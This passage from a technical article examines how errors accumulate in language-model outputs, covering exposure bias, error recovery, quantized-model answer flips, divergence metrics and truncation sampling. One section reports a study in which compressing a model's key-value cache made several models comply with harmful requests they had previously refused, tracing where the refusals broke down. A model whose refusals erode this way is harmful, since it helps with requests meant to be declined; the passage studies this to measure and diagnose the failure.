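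A low error rate is hard to achieve in the situations the program itself reaches, because the demonstrations don't include its mistakes. In the training method DAgger, the program acts, the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and those answers become part of the training data. Reinforcement learning similarly trains language models on text they wrote themselves, although the feedback is usually a score instead of an expert's correction.

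### When longer demonstrations do not make imitation harder

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that a program can avoid the quadratic cost even if it learns only from demonstrations. They analyse the loss that language models normally use in training. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in a given situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

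8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of programs that training could produce, and R is the maximum total reward, which is 1 for a pass-or-fail task. The formula does not include the length of the task.

The proof compares whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. The program and the expert are in the same situation until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever one is acting. One disagreement can lower the total reward by at most R, however many errors follow it. Training keeps the probability of disagreement low because a program that disagrees with the expert in 10 percent of demonstrations is very unlikely to fit hundreds of them by chance, no matter how long each one is.

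This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which starts from an average error rate per step. The same average could come from one error in every output or many errors in a few outputs. Foster and colleagues' bound limits the share of outputs with any disagreement.

The bound also requires that training could produce the expert's behaviour, and in practice it needs a single set of parameters for every step, as in a Transformer. People do not always continue a text in the same way, and when an expert's choices vary like this, the bound shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations. The bound still does not depend on length for pass-or-fail tasks, but if reward builds up at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

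Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The imitators did no worse as the tasks got longer. In simpler experiments with text generation, performance also depended little on length, although the results were less clear.

The guarantee is far too weak to certify a large language model. Eight billion 16-bit weights can take 2 to the power of 128 billion combinations of values. If each combination counts as a possible program, the bound drops below 1 only after about 700 billion demonstrations. The guarantee also doesn't cover a quantized copy, because the copy differs from the original through rounding, and no training on whole texts has limited the share of outputs that rounding changes.

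### Accumulated error and repetition in GPT-2

A language model trains on text that people wrote but generates by continuing its own text, a mismatch called exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) measured its effect in GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model received the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and continued each one up to a length of 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, with extra training on Wikipedia text, stood in for a perfect predictor.

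The researchers added up the token-level divergences between the two models along text that GPT-2 had generated, then compared the sum with the total expected from the average divergence on real text. The sum was 61 percent higher than expected with greedy decoding and 39 percent higher with ordinary sampling.

Arora and colleagues describe the growth as nearly quadratic. The percentage of excess error rose steadily with length, so the total had a quadratic component, but a small one. The total was 1.6 times the predicted value, whereas the worst-case bound would have allowed hundreds of times that value. The stand-in is also imperfect, because a GPT-2 model with extra training may be no better than the original at continuing strange text.

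The logarithm of perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the average divergence on real text, but at only 0.40 with the average accumulated divergence on generated text. The first correlation is close to 1 because the two quantities differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the model. The second appears to come from comparing different lengths of text from the same model, so it is weak evidence about whether perplexity can rank different models.

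Some of GPT-2's outputs got stuck in loops. Given a passage about a blockade in the American Civil War, GPT-2 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, wrote that the British and the Americans had broken the blockade on 23 December, then repeated the sentence over and over. A model learns from ordinary text that a phrase that has recurred several times is likely to recur again, so each repetition tends to make the next one more likely. The loop then continues unless another token becomes the most likely.

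Greedy outputs scored 0.90 on a measure of how many four-token sequences repeat earlier ones, compared with 0.19 for sampled outputs and 0.03 for human text. Perplexity would probably look excellent on the looping text, as it did for the program that cycled through common tokens.

Arora and colleagues argue that accumulated error causes this kind of degeneration. As evidence, they show that methods with less excess error tended to repeat less. However, beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and favours the most probable, had more excess error than greedy choice (70 percent against 61) but repeated itself slightly less.

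Text that avoids loops can still be wrong. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, produced the lowest excess error, 25 percent. But in the continuation that Arora and colleagues print, GPT-2 wrote that General Grant was arrested at the "Battle of Camp Amish", which never happened.

### When a model builds on its own mistakes

An early error can also lead more capable models to make further errors without getting stuck in a loop. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked early versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a number was prime. The models usually began with "yes" or "no" and then explained. When the first word was wrong, they often supported it with false claims. Yet when the researchers presented these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its own as wrong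 and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. The models often had the knowledge to answer correctly but produced an answer before using it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied much longer tasks. They gave models a table of words and their assigned numbers. At every turn, the model had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total. The model had all the information and the full procedure, so a failure meant it had carried out a simple step incorrectly.

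Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, they wrote artificial histories of earlier turns with different shares of wrong answers. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more mistakes, even when its length was the same. They call this effect self-conditioning. Making the models larger did not remove it, but letting them reason before answering greatly reduced it.

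Because self-conditioning starts only after an error has occurred, it changes the chance of recovering from that error but not the probability that an output is free of errors.

### What repair changes

Miranda proposes replacing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on course and off course, and some probability of moving from each to the other at every token. As an illustration, suppose the probability of going off course is 0.0001 per token and the probability of returning is 0.01. An error then lasts for 100 tokens on average, and over a long text the share of time spent off course is

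0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01) = 0.0099

or about 1 percent. Without repair, the same error rate would leave 63 percent of outputs off course after 10,000 tokens.

The 1 percent is the chance that an output is off course at a given moment, such as when the model writes its final answer. The chance that the output contains at least one error is still 63 percent. If only the final answer matters, as it may in a mathematics problem, a corrected mistake does no harm. In a program that has to run exactly as written, writing "But wait" and a corrected line doesn't help unless the model also removes the faulty line.

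Even a small share of permanent errors brings back the exponential decay, although at a slower rate. The last column of the table assumes that the model can never repair 5 percent of its errors.

| Length in tokens | On course, no repair | On course, every error repairable | On course, 5% of errors permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 99% | 94% |
| 100,000 | Almost 0 | 99% | 60% |

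If 5 percent of errors are permanent, the length at which half the outputs fail rises from about 7,000 tokens to about 140,000. A model that repairs most of its errors can therefore write far longer outputs than it could if every error were permanent, but most outputs still fail at some length.

### How often models recover

Of the 358 solutions in which Ko and colleagues found a cliff token, 32.4 percent still ended correctly. The share rose with size within both model families that they tested at several sizes:

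| Model | Solutions with a cliff token | Ended correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58 | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69 | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 35% |

Nearly half of the 358 solutions had more than one cliff token. Qwen3-4B's solution with the miscalculated 443 had two. Its success probability rose from 0.34 to 0.44 between them, fell to 0.16 at the second, and then climbed to 0.80.

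This recovery was unusual for that point in the solution. A success probability of 0.16 means that only about 16 percent of rollouts ended correctly, including those in which the model noticed and repaired its mistake. Because the success probability before a token equals the average of its possible values after the token, at most 0.16/0.80, or 20 percent, of continuations from there could ever reach 0.80. The true chance of recovery may have been somewhat higher than estimated, since rollouts on AIME problems stopped after 4,096 tokens and a slower repair would have counted as a failure.

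The shares in the table are not pure repair rates either, because a solution whose success probability falls from 0.9 to 0.65 has a cliff token but will probably still end correctly. Many of Qwen3-8B's cliff tokens are also likely to be false alarms, with nothing to repair.

An experiment by Ko and colleagues is a better guide to how often models recover. They took wrong solutions and generated new rollouts from just after the first cliff token. Depending on the model, 20 to 49 percent of these rollouts succeeded on GSM1K and 15 to 43 percent on MATH500, so these models could often recover but failed more often. If they repaired a third of all errors and the rest were permanent, the loss after 10,000 tokens in the illustration would fall only from 63 to 49 percent.

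The upward trend with model size in the table suggests that larger models recover more often, but it doesn't show how much more often, or whether they also recover in long programs.

### Checking the text along the way

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* considers a perfect external checker that periodically inspects the text and replaces any faulty part before the model continues. An early error then affects later tokens only until the next inspection. Miranda suggests using a program like the proof checker Lean, which can reject an invalid step and let the model try again, to test whether such a system follows LeCun's formula or the two-state model. The proposal does not include results.

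Checking text as it is generated works well only if the checker can recognise an error from what has been written so far. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* argues that code suits this approach because its tokens depend mostly on their neighbours, so errors stay local and are easy to find. In a poem, a word may depend on the rhyme and tone of lines not yet written. The paper measures these dependencies over only 32 tokens per text, too few to capture a file name that must match one several hundred lines earlier. A syntax checker would find a missing bracket at once, but it would accept "result.csv" in place of "results.csv", and the mistake would appear only when the program ran.

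## Compressed models whose averages look safe

A quantized copy can match its original's benchmark score while answering many questions differently. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) call a change from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, a flip. They applied six quantization methods to five chat models and tested the copies on seven sets of questions. Accuracy mostly stayed within one percentage point of the original's. One 8-bit method flipped about 1 percent of answers, but the other methods often flipped 5 percent or more, and in one case 13.6 percent.

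Random noise has the same effect. When Dutta and colleagues added a little noise to the weights of Llama 3 8B, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 49.39 to 48.97 percent, but 8.23 percent of its answers flipped. About 4.3 percent of the answers therefore went from right to wrong and 3.9 percent from wrong to right.

### Why flips cancel out

Compression corrects about as many answers as it spoils, which is odd because a multiple-choice question with four options offers three ways to lose a right answer and only one way to gain it. Dutta and colleagues explain this balance by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's top two options. When the margin is small, a small disturbance can swap the two. Models tend to have smaller margins on questions they get wrong, and those answers changed at least twice as often as the right ones.

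Many of the wrong answers that changed became correct. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the total number of changes is 43 percent higher when it includes changes from one wrong answer to another as well as flips between right and wrong. If the flips split evenly between the two directions, 54 percent of the wrong answers that changed became right. Picking one of the other three options at random would give 33 percent, so the model's second choice must often have been the correct answer.

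KL divergence does not cancel in this way, because a shift in either direction adds to it. Across models and quantization methods, mean KL divergence and the share of flips on MMLU had a rank correlation of 0.981, which is strong evidence in favour of an average. But an MMLU answer is a single token, so that average covers only answer tokens, whereas most tokens in a worked solution are not part of the answer. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning, 8-bit and 4-bit copies made by one common method flipped 10 to 25 percent of answers. Either one changed token per solution or hundreds of small changes could produce that result.

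Flips can leave accuracy unchanged, but Dutta and colleagues argue that compressed copies with many flips are also worse at open-ended conversation. To test this, they had GPT-4 grade 80 two-turn dialogues. All six copies of Llama 2 70B scored between 6.80 and 7.23, below the original's 7.43. The pattern did not hold for Llama 2 13B. Its 4-bit copy, made with the same common method, scored 6.81, above the original's 6.52.

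### From divergence to changed tokens

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, scored 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models on fixed text to measure how many top choices change for a given average divergence. The share of tokens with a new top choice was close to the mean total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95 percent of the copies between 0.89 and 1.29. At the average overlap of 0.99 that Helcig and colleagues use as their threshold, about one token in 100 would therefore have a new top choice.

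KL divergence is harder to convert into a number of changed tokens. If a disturbance slightly shifts the model's token scores, the margin between the top two tokens changes in proportion to the shift, but KL divergence grows with its square. The number of changed tokens therefore grows with the square root of the divergence, and it matters whether the root is taken before or after averaging. Suppose every token in one text has a divergence of 0.01 nats, while in another text one token in 100 has a divergence of 1 nat and the rest have none. Both texts have a mean divergence of 0.01 nats, but the average of the square roots is 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second, so the second should have about a tenth as many changed tokens.

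A few large values can make the mean look worse than the number of changes warrants. Felicio found this on GSM8K solutions, where the models are nearly certain of most tokens and a few tokens account for most of the divergence. Ranking copies of one model on one text by KL divergence put only 0.2 percent of pairs in the wrong order. Across different models and texts, the figure was 10.8 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for total variation.

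A compressed model's mean divergence and a correct count of its changed tokens may both fail to predict its accuracy. Felicio compared two copies of Gemma-3-4B made by different methods of pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. On GSM8K, both had a mean divergence of 0.10 nats and nearly the same share of changed tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy while the other gained 4.8. We can't tell from this comparison whether the worse copy failed at one token per solution or at many.

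### Choosing among good copies

People who download a quantized model usually have to choose among several decent copies, and averages help least with that choice. Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model, on tasks that included programming, mathematics and following instructions. Across all the copies, the rank correlation between mean KL divergence and the combined score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant.

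This is partly a result of how the researchers defined the "close" group, since they drew its boundary where the correlation stopped being significant. They repeated the analysis with copies that kept at least 99 percent of the original's score and got correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. This test is fairer, but copies with nearly equal scores differ partly by luck, which no measure could predict. The groups also had only 18 and 22 copies, so the analysis could have missed a moderate correlation. When the researchers included copies that had lost up to 2.5 percent, the correlations returned to −0.55 and −0.47.

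In the close groups, the 99th percentile of KL divergence had correlations of −0.11 and −0.21 with the score, about as weak as the mean's. The researchers tried 14 variants, including medians, perplexity and longer contexts, but not the maximum or the largest divergence in each answer.

Their explanation starts from an identity. On a benchmark of N questions, each marked right or wrong,

copy's score − original's score = (gains − losses) / N

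where gains are questions that only the copy gets right and losses are questions that only the original gets right. Suppose 40 of 500 answers flip. With 20 gains and 20 losses the score stays the same, and with 12 gains and 28 losses it falls by 3.2 points. In the close groups, KL divergence tracked the total number of flips, with correlations of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, but had no reliable relation to the share that were gains. This agrees with the findings on MMLU: the mean measures how much a copy's answers change, not whether they get worse.

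The researchers also measured divergence on individual answers to programming problems. They compared one Qwen copy with each of five others on the problems that only one of the two solved. The copy with the lower divergence on a problem was the one that solved it only 42 to 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. One reason may be that many different programs solve the same problem, so a copy can depart from the original's wording and still be right. Each divergence figure is also an average over an answer's tokens, so a single token that made the program fail would barely have raised it.

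### The MiniMax-M2.5 reversal

Unsloth reports that, of two compressed copies of the large model MiniMax-M2.5, the one with worse averages did better on tasks. Unsloth made one of the copies, and a publisher called AesSedai made the other.

| | Unsloth, IQ2_XXS | AesSedai, IQ3_S |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.03 | 8.28 |
| Mean KL divergence (nats) | 0.355 | 0.244 |
| Size | 11 GB smaller | |
| LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro | Better | Worse |

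Unsloth's page swaps the labels for perplexity and KL divergence. The table follows the model card for the larger copy, QuantPasture's *MiniMax M2.5 GGUF*, which lists 8.2849 as the perplexity and 0.2441 as the divergence.

Unsloth made the winning copy, but credits the task results to Benjamin Marie, who writes The Weekly Kaitchup, a newsletter on running language models. In *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, Marie says the tests used only 500 questions from MMLU-Pro and 100 problems from LiveCodeBench, both standard benchmarks, because each copy took 10 to 20 hours to test. If two copies each solve about half of 100 problems, and their results are independent, their scores can easily differ by 10 points by chance. With 500 questions, chance can easily produce a gap of about 4 or 5 points. Since both copies faced the same questions, the real uncertainty may be smaller.

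Neither copy's averages looked safe. The larger copy's perplexity was 17 percent higher than the original's, and the smaller copy's was about 28 percent higher if both publishers measured perplexity on the same text. The Weekly Kaitchup reports that even 4-bit copies of this model could perform far worse than the original, although compressing Qwen3.5 397B to 2 bits with similar methods barely harmed it.

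The reversal could have occurred without any rare bad tokens. Quantization tools often use sample text to decide which weights to store most precisely. According to Unsloth, most publishers' samples resemble the standard test, which uses Wikipedia passages in 512-token windows, while its own samples are long chats and examples of tool use. A copy tuned on Wikipedia-like text would then do well on perplexity and KL divergence without being better at programming. This explanation is plausible, though Unsloth has a commercial interest in it. If it is correct, the problem is the choice of test text rather than the averaging.

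### Long inputs

The damage from quantization can also depend on how much the model has to read. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five quantization methods on five models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, using 9,700 examples. In some tasks, the model had to retrieve a fact hidden in up to 128,000 tokens of text. In others, it had to write biographies or stories, typically 250 to 650 tokens long.

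The 8-bit copies lost less than one point on average. The 4-bit methods lost 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points, mostly in retrieval from long inputs. These losses grew with input length, and the worst case averaged 23 points at 128,000 tokens. Losses in other languages were up to five times as large as in English. On a multilingual retrieval test, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with one 4-bit method, while the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6 with the same method.

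The long outputs degraded less. Accuracy scores for biographies fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points at 4 bits, and Mekala and colleagues attribute most of that drop to answers that contained no checkable claim. Llama 3.1 70B gave such answers 29 percent of the time at full precision and 52 percent after 4-bit quantization. Declining to answer more often is a change in the model's general behaviour, unlike a single wrong date.

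These are task scores, so they don't show where in an answer the compressed copies went wrong. Retrieval answers are short and have to match exactly, so one wrong token is enough to fail, but a copy that can no longer retrieve the fact would fail too. The study also didn't measure KL divergence, so it doesn't prove that an average over equally long texts would have missed the drop in scores. It does give a reason to distrust averages from 512-token windows for a model that will be used on whole books.

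### The first divergent token

A tester has to check individual positions to find where a compressed copy's output diverges from the original model's. Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure for this in *Divergent Token Metrics*. The original model continues a prompt with greedy decoding. The tester feeds that text to the copy and finds the first position where the copy's top choice differs from the token the original generated. If the models match on 37 tokens and differ at the 38th, the score is 37. Higher is better, and a copy that matches throughout scores the full length of the continuation. The copy can score all positions in a single pass, so the test takes as little compute as measuring perplexity.

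Although this method scores fixed text, it shows exactly where a compressed copy generating on its own would first differ from the original's text, unless the hardware's rounding varies between runs. This works because both models would have written the same tokens up to that point, so the method can't reliably show where later differences would occur.

Deiseroth and colleagues prove that two models can have almost equal perplexity but differ in every greedy choice. For example, suppose a model always gives two tokens probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, and a copy gives them 0.499 and 0.501. Their perplexities on any text made of these tokens differ by at most 0.4 percent, but greedy decoding picks a different token every time. The KL divergence between them is 0.000008 nats per token, or 0.08 nats over 10,000 tokens. If both models sample a text of that length, the probability of any event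 therefore differs by at most 0.2 between them, so the copy is a much closer match than a comparison of greedy outputs would suggest.

They also show that one kind of average does limit the number of changed tokens. If the copy's top choice differs from the original's token, the copy must have given the original's token a probability of at most one half, which costs at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of loss. On text that the original wrote, therefore,

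number of changed tokens ≤ copy's total loss / ln 2

If the mean loss is 0.01 nats over 1,000 tokens, at most 14 tokens can change. This limit is useful only when the original model is nearly certain of every token, because even a perfect copy has a high loss on text that is hard to predict.

Deiseroth and colleagues used the first divergent token to guide pruning of Llama 2 models. They gave the models 100-token prompts and compared continuations of up to 100 tokens. Removing the smallest weights should do less harm than removing the same number at random. The first divergent token distinguished the two cases even where perplexity did no better than guessing, so it can detect slight damage that perplexity misses.

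A compressed model's text can diverge from the original's without being worse, so divergence alone is less informative about harm. *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) compared a 4-bit copy with the original model and found almost the same probabilities at most tokens. The copy chose a different token where the top two were nearly tied, and the rest of the sentence then differed too, sometimes becoming unnatural. But a near-tie can also mean that both tokens are good ways to continue. All 15 of the answers that Helcig and colleagues tested diverged from the original model's, but they judged the differences to be only stylistic.

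To prove that a token caused a failure, the tester has to put the compressed model's token into the original model's text, let the original finish the text many times, and check whether it succeeds less often. The tester can also do the reverse, giving the compressed model the original's token and checking whether it recovers. If it still fails, later tokens also contribute to the failure. Fu and colleagues used the first kind of swap to compare neutral and divergent differences, but they continued the text only to the end of a sentence and used two separately trained models.

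### Hesitation in quantized reasoning models

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, published by researchers at Meta in June 2026, links divergence at particular words to failed answers. In its main example, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 85.6 percent of the problems in MATH-500 at full precision, while a 3-bit copy solved 47.0 percent. The average chain of thought grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. On programming problems, accuracy fell from 17.5 to 4.5 percent and the reasoning doubled in length. A 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4 points on average from the same compression.

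The researchers produced the earlier ranking, which had words such as "Wait" and "But" at the top, by averaging the KL divergence for each token that the copy had chosen at least 50 times. Mathematical symbols and formatting had the lowest averages. KL divergence also rose with the original's uncertainty, measured as entropy (rank correlation 0.92). *Precision on Demand* (2026) reports that in another small model, changes of top choice were also more common where uncertainty was higher.

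They then sorted the wrong answers, using GPT-5 as a judge after checking it against human labels. The full-precision model made 72 errors on the 500 problems. In 19 of them, it had reached the right answer but abandoned it or never committed to it, which the researchers call overthinking. The 3-bit copy made 265 errors, 139 of them from overthinking. Overthinking therefore accounts for 120 of the 193 additional errors, or 62 percent.

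To test whether the words themselves matter, the researchers made 50 tokens that express doubt or a change of direction less likely at every step. Across five models and several quantization methods, this shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23 percent on average and usually preserved or improved accuracy. Overthinking errors in the 3-bit copy fell by up to 58 percent. Penalising 50 random tokens had no consistent effect, and penalising the 50 tokens with the lowest divergence lengthened the reasoning by up to 41 percent and reduced accuracy.

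That is good evidence that a class of tokens contributes to the failures. It does not show that one token ruins an answer, because the penalty applies to all 50 tokens throughout the text, where they may occur hundreds of times. The failure is also common enough that any accuracy test would have exposed it. The method would overlook a rare failure. If a copy wrote the digit 7 correctly thousands of times but made one disastrous error with it, the average divergence for "7" would stay low, and the digit would appear among the safe mathematical tokens.

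Bao, Yan and colleagues (2026) followed up in *RATIO* with penalties fitted to each model. A shift in probabilities on fixed text does not by itself show that a token harms the reasoning, so they also checked candidate tokens in solutions that the copies had generated freely. For the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, they chose 21 tokens and gave each its own penalty. In a 3-bit copy, these penalties raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 30.9 to 40.7 percent and made the reasoning 51 percent shorter. The earlier uniform penalty raised accuracy to 37.8 percent.

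The full-precision model scored 60.1 percent, so the tailored penalties recovered only a third of the loss. The rest could come from calculation errors, other words or a general decline in ability. The damage also varies between studies. For the same model and nominally the same 3-bit method, the Meta researchers measured 71.6 percent on MATH-500 with 6,800 tokens per solution, while Bao and colleagues measured 54.0 percent with 24,300. The full-precision model's scores match in the two studies, which suggests that details of the quantization caused the difference.

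### Lost refusals after cache compression

While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the key-value cache and rereads them for each new token. The cache takes up a lot of memory for long texts, so many systems store it with fewer bits without compressing the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests when the cache is compressed. They took the requests that a model refused with an uncompressed cache and counted how many it complied with after compression. The models generated answers of at most 256 tokens with greedy decoding, and a separate classifier model judged them.

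With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals on a set of 520 requests, while its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original value. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.7 percent of its refusals with a 3-bit cache, although its perplexity rose to 31. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3 percent with a 4-bit cache, but its perplexity had already risen to 1,803 times the original value at 6 bits. Judging by perplexity alone, one would therefore notice the problem in Qwen, miss it in Mistral and expect a larger loss of refusals in Llama than occurred.

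A perplexity ratio of 1.03 is also less reassuring than it looks. It means an extra loss of about 0.03 nats per token, or about 7.6 nats over a 256-token answer. A total KL divergence of that size would be too large for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee anything.

In a separate test, Xu and colleagues located the first token at which each flipped answer departed from the original refusal:

| First different token | Qwen-2.5-7B (465 answers) | Mistral-7B (50 answers) |
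|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 100% | 8% |
| Positions 2 to 10 | 0% | 74% |
| After position 10 | 0% | 18% |

This applies the concept of the first divergent token to a behaviour that matters, and it fits the idea that a few early tokens decide whether a model refuses. An average over ordinary text would be unlikely to detect such a change, because ordinary text contains few places where a refusal could begin.

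The positions alone do not establish that the early tokens caused the failures. Greedy outputs from a compressed model often diverge from the original's within a few words, so the positions should be compared with those in answers that remained refusals. If those answers also diverged by the tenth token, an early difference would not distinguish the failures. The compressed cache also affects every later token, so a copy could have complied even if its first few words had matched the original's. For Qwen, whose perplexity had become much worse, damage throughout the answer is likely. Mistral is the better candidate for a failure that begins at one or a few tokens, and swapping the token at the first difference in those 50 answers would show how many of the failures that token explains.

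## Decoding rules and the chance of at least one bad token

Suppose a copy agrees with the reference except for a small leak. At every step it gives 0.01 percent of the probability to tokens that make no sense there, such as a Thai word in an English sentence, and scales the sensible tokens down slightly to make room. The reference gives the nonsense tokens no probability at all. The KL divergence at each token is then

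KL = −ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0001 nats

which is a tenth of Copy C's. If the copy samples from its full distribution, the chance that n tokens include at least one nonsense token is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad token is 1 percent for a 100-token answer, 9.5 percent for 1,000 tokens and 63 percent for 10,000. Lowering it to 1 percent for 10,000 tokens would require a per-token chance of about one in a million.

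Summing the divergence over the whole output helps here. At 0.0001 nats per token, the sum for 10,000 tokens is 1 nat, so Pinsker's inequality caps the gap between the two models at 0.71. The true gap is 0.63. Tail averages and maxima don't help, because the divergence is the same at every position.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Measured from the reference to the copy, it heavily penalises a copy that omits a token the reference uses, but hardly penalises one that adds a token the reference never uses. Measured from the copy to the reference, it would be infinite if the copy added such a token.

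### Why models leak

The training loss has the same asymmetry. If a token turns up to which the model gave almost no probability, the loss is enormous, so it pays to keep a little probability on everything. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, therefore describe a model's next-token distribution as a mixture:

model(x) = λ × true(x) + (1 − λ) × smooth(x)

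Here "true" is the distribution that produced the training text, "smooth" is nearly even over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to 1 (0.9999 in the leak example). No single nonsense token looks dangerous, because the remaining 0.01 percent is spread over 200,000 tokens, which gives each a chance of one in two billion. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) attributes the poor quality of text sampled from the full distribution to this "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens.

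Hewitt and colleagues show the worst case with a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting phrases in its training text. They mixed in a small, equal probability for every word. Once the model drew a word that had never followed the previous four, it had no counts for the new phrase, so it drew the next word almost at random. From then on, the text was a string of unrelated words. Neural language models handle unfamiliar text much better, so a nonsense token doesn't always spoil the output.

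### Cutting off the tail

Most systems avoid sampling the least likely tokens by truncation, which sets their probability to zero and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the "So long and thanks for" example, "all" and "the" add up to 0.77 and "your" brings the total to 0.92, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps these three and drops "that".

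In the leak example, the sensible tokens hold 99.99 percent of the probability. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.999, one of the settings Anthropic describes as typical for Claude, keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping once their total reaches 99.9 percent. If every sensible token ranks above every nonsense token, this excludes all the nonsense, and the chance of at least one nonsense token falls from 63 percent to zero.

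A third rule, which Hewitt and colleagues call epsilon-sampling, keeps every token above a fixed probability, such as 0.0003. This should work under their mixture because nonsense tokens get so little probability. If the even part never holds more than 20 percent of the probability and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a nonsense token has a probability of at most about 0.2/50,000, or 0.000004. Any token well above that must come from the true distribution.

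The assumption that a model spreads its errors evenly is the weak point. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove without it that a probability cut-off can remove every nonsense token. Suppose the model never gives a sensible token less than e^(−δ) times its true probability. The sensible tokens then have a total probability of at least e^(−δ), so no nonsense token can have more than 1 − e^(−δ), and a cut-off at that value removes all the nonsense tokens.

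For the guarantee to hold when the model may underestimate sensible tokens by 10 percent, the cut-off has to be 0.1, which would also remove "that" in the example. A cut-off of 0.0003 carries the guarantee only if the model never underestimates a sensible token by more than 0.03 percent. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that no cut-off can remove a bad token while keeping a good one that has a lower probability. In the factorisation example, the reference gives the wrong digit 7 a probability of 0.1, so none of the usual settings would remove it.

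### When the right token is improbable

Truncation also removes good tokens. Hewitt and colleagues report that GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 then removes every other token, so the model can't begin a document with "Donald Duck". This rule can remove a token with a probability of almost 1 − p. Drawing more samples can then no longer produce a correct answer that needs that token.

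Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often truncation would exclude a word that a person actually wrote. They scored 5,261 passages of fiction, news and encyclopedia text with five open models:

| Rule | Tokens kept on average | Probability kept | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 10 | 82% | 18.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 92% | 8.1% |
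| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 86 | 92% | 8.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 211 | 96% | 4.7% |
| Fixed cut-off of 0.0003 | 91 | 96% | 4.2% |

The fixed cut-off excludes half as many of the tokens that human writers chose as nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 does, while keeping about the same number of tokens. It keeps more candidates where many words would fit and fewer where one token has nearly all the probability.

The last two columns nearly add up to 100 percent in every row. People picked tokens from the tail about as often as the models predicted, so most of what these rules remove is ordinary language. However, these averages are far too coarse to show a leak of 0.01 percent. They also come from prose, where many words would fit and excluding one loses some variety. In a program, the excluded token may be the only correct file name.

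On reasoning problems, the benefit of truncation can far outweigh this drawback. In *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each GSM8K problem from a model with half a billion parameters and took the most common one. Accuracy was 30.2 percent when they sampled from the full distribution, 35.5 percent with nucleus sampling and 39.2 percent when they cut every token with a probability below 0.05. The 0.05 cut-off is more than 100 times the one in the table.

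They also tried taking the top token whenever its probability was below 0.3 and sampling freely otherwise, which raised accuracy by only one point. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from unlikely tokens sampled at steps where the model had a fairly good first choice. Ko and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since more than half of Llama-3.1-8B's cliff tokens were ones that sampling picked over the model's top choice. Larger models put more of their probability on the top token, so they probably have less to gain from avoiding unlikely tokens.

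### Greedy choice and the margin

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which is almost never a nonsense token. It can still get a model stuck in a repetition loop, and tiny changes can alter the output wherever the top two tokens are nearly tied.

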